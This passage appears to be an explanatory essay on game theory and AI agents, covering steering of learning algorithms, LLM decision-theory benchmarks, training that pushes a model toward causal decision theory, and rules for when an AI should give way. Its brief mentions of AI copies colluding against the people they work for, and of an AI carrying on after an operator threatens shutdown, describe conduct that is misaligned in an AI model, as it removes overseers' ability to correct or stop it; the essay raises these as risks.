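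If an AI has only two actions, an opponent steering it can't get more than a leader's payoff. With three or more, Deng and colleagues show that in some games the opponent can do better than a leader against several popular learning methods, including ones that rely on running totals. The AI can prevent this by also checking, for each action, whether another would have done better in the rounds when it played that action, though the opponent can still get the leader's payoff.

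Steering can take a long time if the person doesn't know which commitment is best. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes games where, against some learners, the number of rounds needed to find it grows exponentially with the number of actions, but against others it grows much more slowly. The guarantee also weakens when the person faces several learners at once. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the steering player gets less than a leader would, although it can still guarantee itself a lower payoff.

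Few individuals would accept 200 bad rounds for later gains, but a large company or another AI might. People also learn from experience, so an AI with a fixed policy could steer them in the same way. If it refused every complaint for long enough, most customers would probably stop complaining.

### How language models reason about prediction

Whether an AI gives way may also depend on the decision theory it follows. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues introduced a dataset, now called DTBench, of questions about Newcomb-like problems. According to Epoch AI, the current version has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 about the model's own views. One question with a correct answer, quoted in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), is whether someone about to face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes should buy and wear a sleep mask. One question about the model's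 views is what to do in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of oneself.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gets 98% of the objective questions right, compared with 40% for random guessing. The best models can therefore work out what each theory recommends, but their scores don't show which recommendation they would follow.

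Most capable AI systems seem to favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* reports an informal check in early 2026 in which all seven models tested did so. It also cites a 2024 finding that models which reason better about these problems take one box more often. When the prize in the opaque box fell from $1,000,000 to $1,001, DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both. Evidential decision theory recommends this switch unless the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time, so the switch may be principled, although the post suggests otherwise. DeepSeek assumed 99% accuracy and correctly calculated average payoffs of about $991 for one box and $1,010 for both. Grok calculated about the same averages but still took one box.

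A preference for one box doesn't show how a model would respond to the supplier's contract. Evidential and causal decision theory both recommend paying $49 in a single purchase once the model has seen the contract. An updateless agent might refuse if refusing such contracts had looked like the best policy beforehand.

Models that reason well about their copies can also misjudge others. Chan (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings*, studied cases where agents affect each other's choices without communicating. In a separate comment on another post's experiments, Chan agreed that they showed language models reasoning superrationally, as Hofstadter recommended. Such reasoning seems to help some recent models avoid defecting against identical copies. But a model that expects a different model to reason the same way may cooperate and get the worst outcome if the other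 defects. Chan saw some evidence that GPT-5 is vulnerable to this.

#### Training against copies

Training can change these tendencies without anyone intending it. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which the model Kimi K2.6 read 32 versions of a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. In one version, two market vendors each decide whether to hold their price or cut it. If both copies cooperated, each got 1 point, and if both defected, each got 0. If only one defected, it got 2 and the other lost 1.

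The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt and graded each answer by its average score against the other 15. If half the answers cooperate, the cooperators average −0.07 and the defectors 1.07. Training reinforces answers that score above the group's average, so it favours defection, even though every answer would score 1 if all cooperated and 0 if all defected. Bell and colleagues' simple learners went wrong in Newcomb's problem for much the same reason.

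After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to call causal decision theory correct. On the 130 questions about its views, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and two changed the other way. Kimi agreed that cooperating with a twin was irrational in none of 20 attempts before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards.

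The researchers designed the training to produce this effect with few resources, and they don't know how large it would be in the more varied training that companies use. They think companies may be able to override it by training for the views they want. If the effect carried over, the consequences for people would be mixed. Anyone who can predict a causal agent can exploit it, as in the adversarial offer, but copies that defect against each other are less likely to collude against the people they work for.

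All of these experiments use puzzles that probably appeared in the models' training data. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that such games are weak evidence of how more advanced agents will behave in real settings, partly because small changes in wording can change a model's choice. It recommends instead measuring particular properties across many tasks, such as whether an agent keeps commitments that work against its interests and how easily others can exploit it.

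### Choosing when an AI should give way

Developers have to decide what their systems will do when someone holds out for a better deal. Suppose the purchasing agent deals with 100 suppliers. Ninety learn its rule and ask for the price that gains them the most. The other ten have already bound themselves to $49 and can't go lower. The table compares three rules, including the probabilistic refusal that Yudkowsky proposed.

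| Agent's rule | Manufacturer's gain | Suppliers' gain | Sales lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay up to $49 | $100 | $900 | 0 |
| Never pay more than $45 | $450 | $450 | 10 |
| Pay $45, and accept $49 just under five times in nine | $456 | $500 | About 4 |

The agent that always gives way loses no sales, but the manufacturer gets only a tenth of the gains, and its customers may pay higher prices as a result. The agent that never pays more than $45 protects the manufacturer at the expense of the ten suppliers who had committed themselves before they knew the rule. Probabilistic refusal is better for both sides than the fixed limit, although it treats the ten suppliers unequally because chance decides which of them make the sale.

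Refusing to yield is harder to justify when a clash can injure someone. Suppose 100 drivers meet a self-driving car, and ten of them will go straight whatever the car does. A car that never gave way would crash into all ten. Even with probabilistic refusal, the car would have to crash deliberately about once in every 1,000 encounters if a crash is worth −95. No company could defend that, so its cars have to give way and leave deterrence to others, such as police who fine drivers for cutting in. Passengers then wait longer because the cars always yield.

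The agent could also decide whether to give way based on why someone is holding out. It could pay suppliers who bound themselves before they knew about it and refuse those who did so to exploit it. This would deter exploitation and save the ten sales if the agent could tell the two groups apart. But exploiters would learn to look like the others, and the agent would need to collect a great deal of information about everyone it dealt with. It would also mistakenly refuse some suppliers who really had no choice.

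The developer also has to define what counts as a threat. Workers who vote to strike unless their pay rises have made a conditional commitment, and so have customers who organise a boycott. An employer's AI that never yielded to threats could treat both as extortion. The workers would then have to give in or endure a long strike, even if a human manager would have compromised.

A rule against giving in to threats is most dangerous if it covers threats from the people responsible for the AI. An operator who says "stop, or I will shut you down" is making a conditional threat, and an AI that ignored threats might carry on. The developer can exempt the operator from the rule, but then anyone who convincingly impersonates the operator can make the AI give in.
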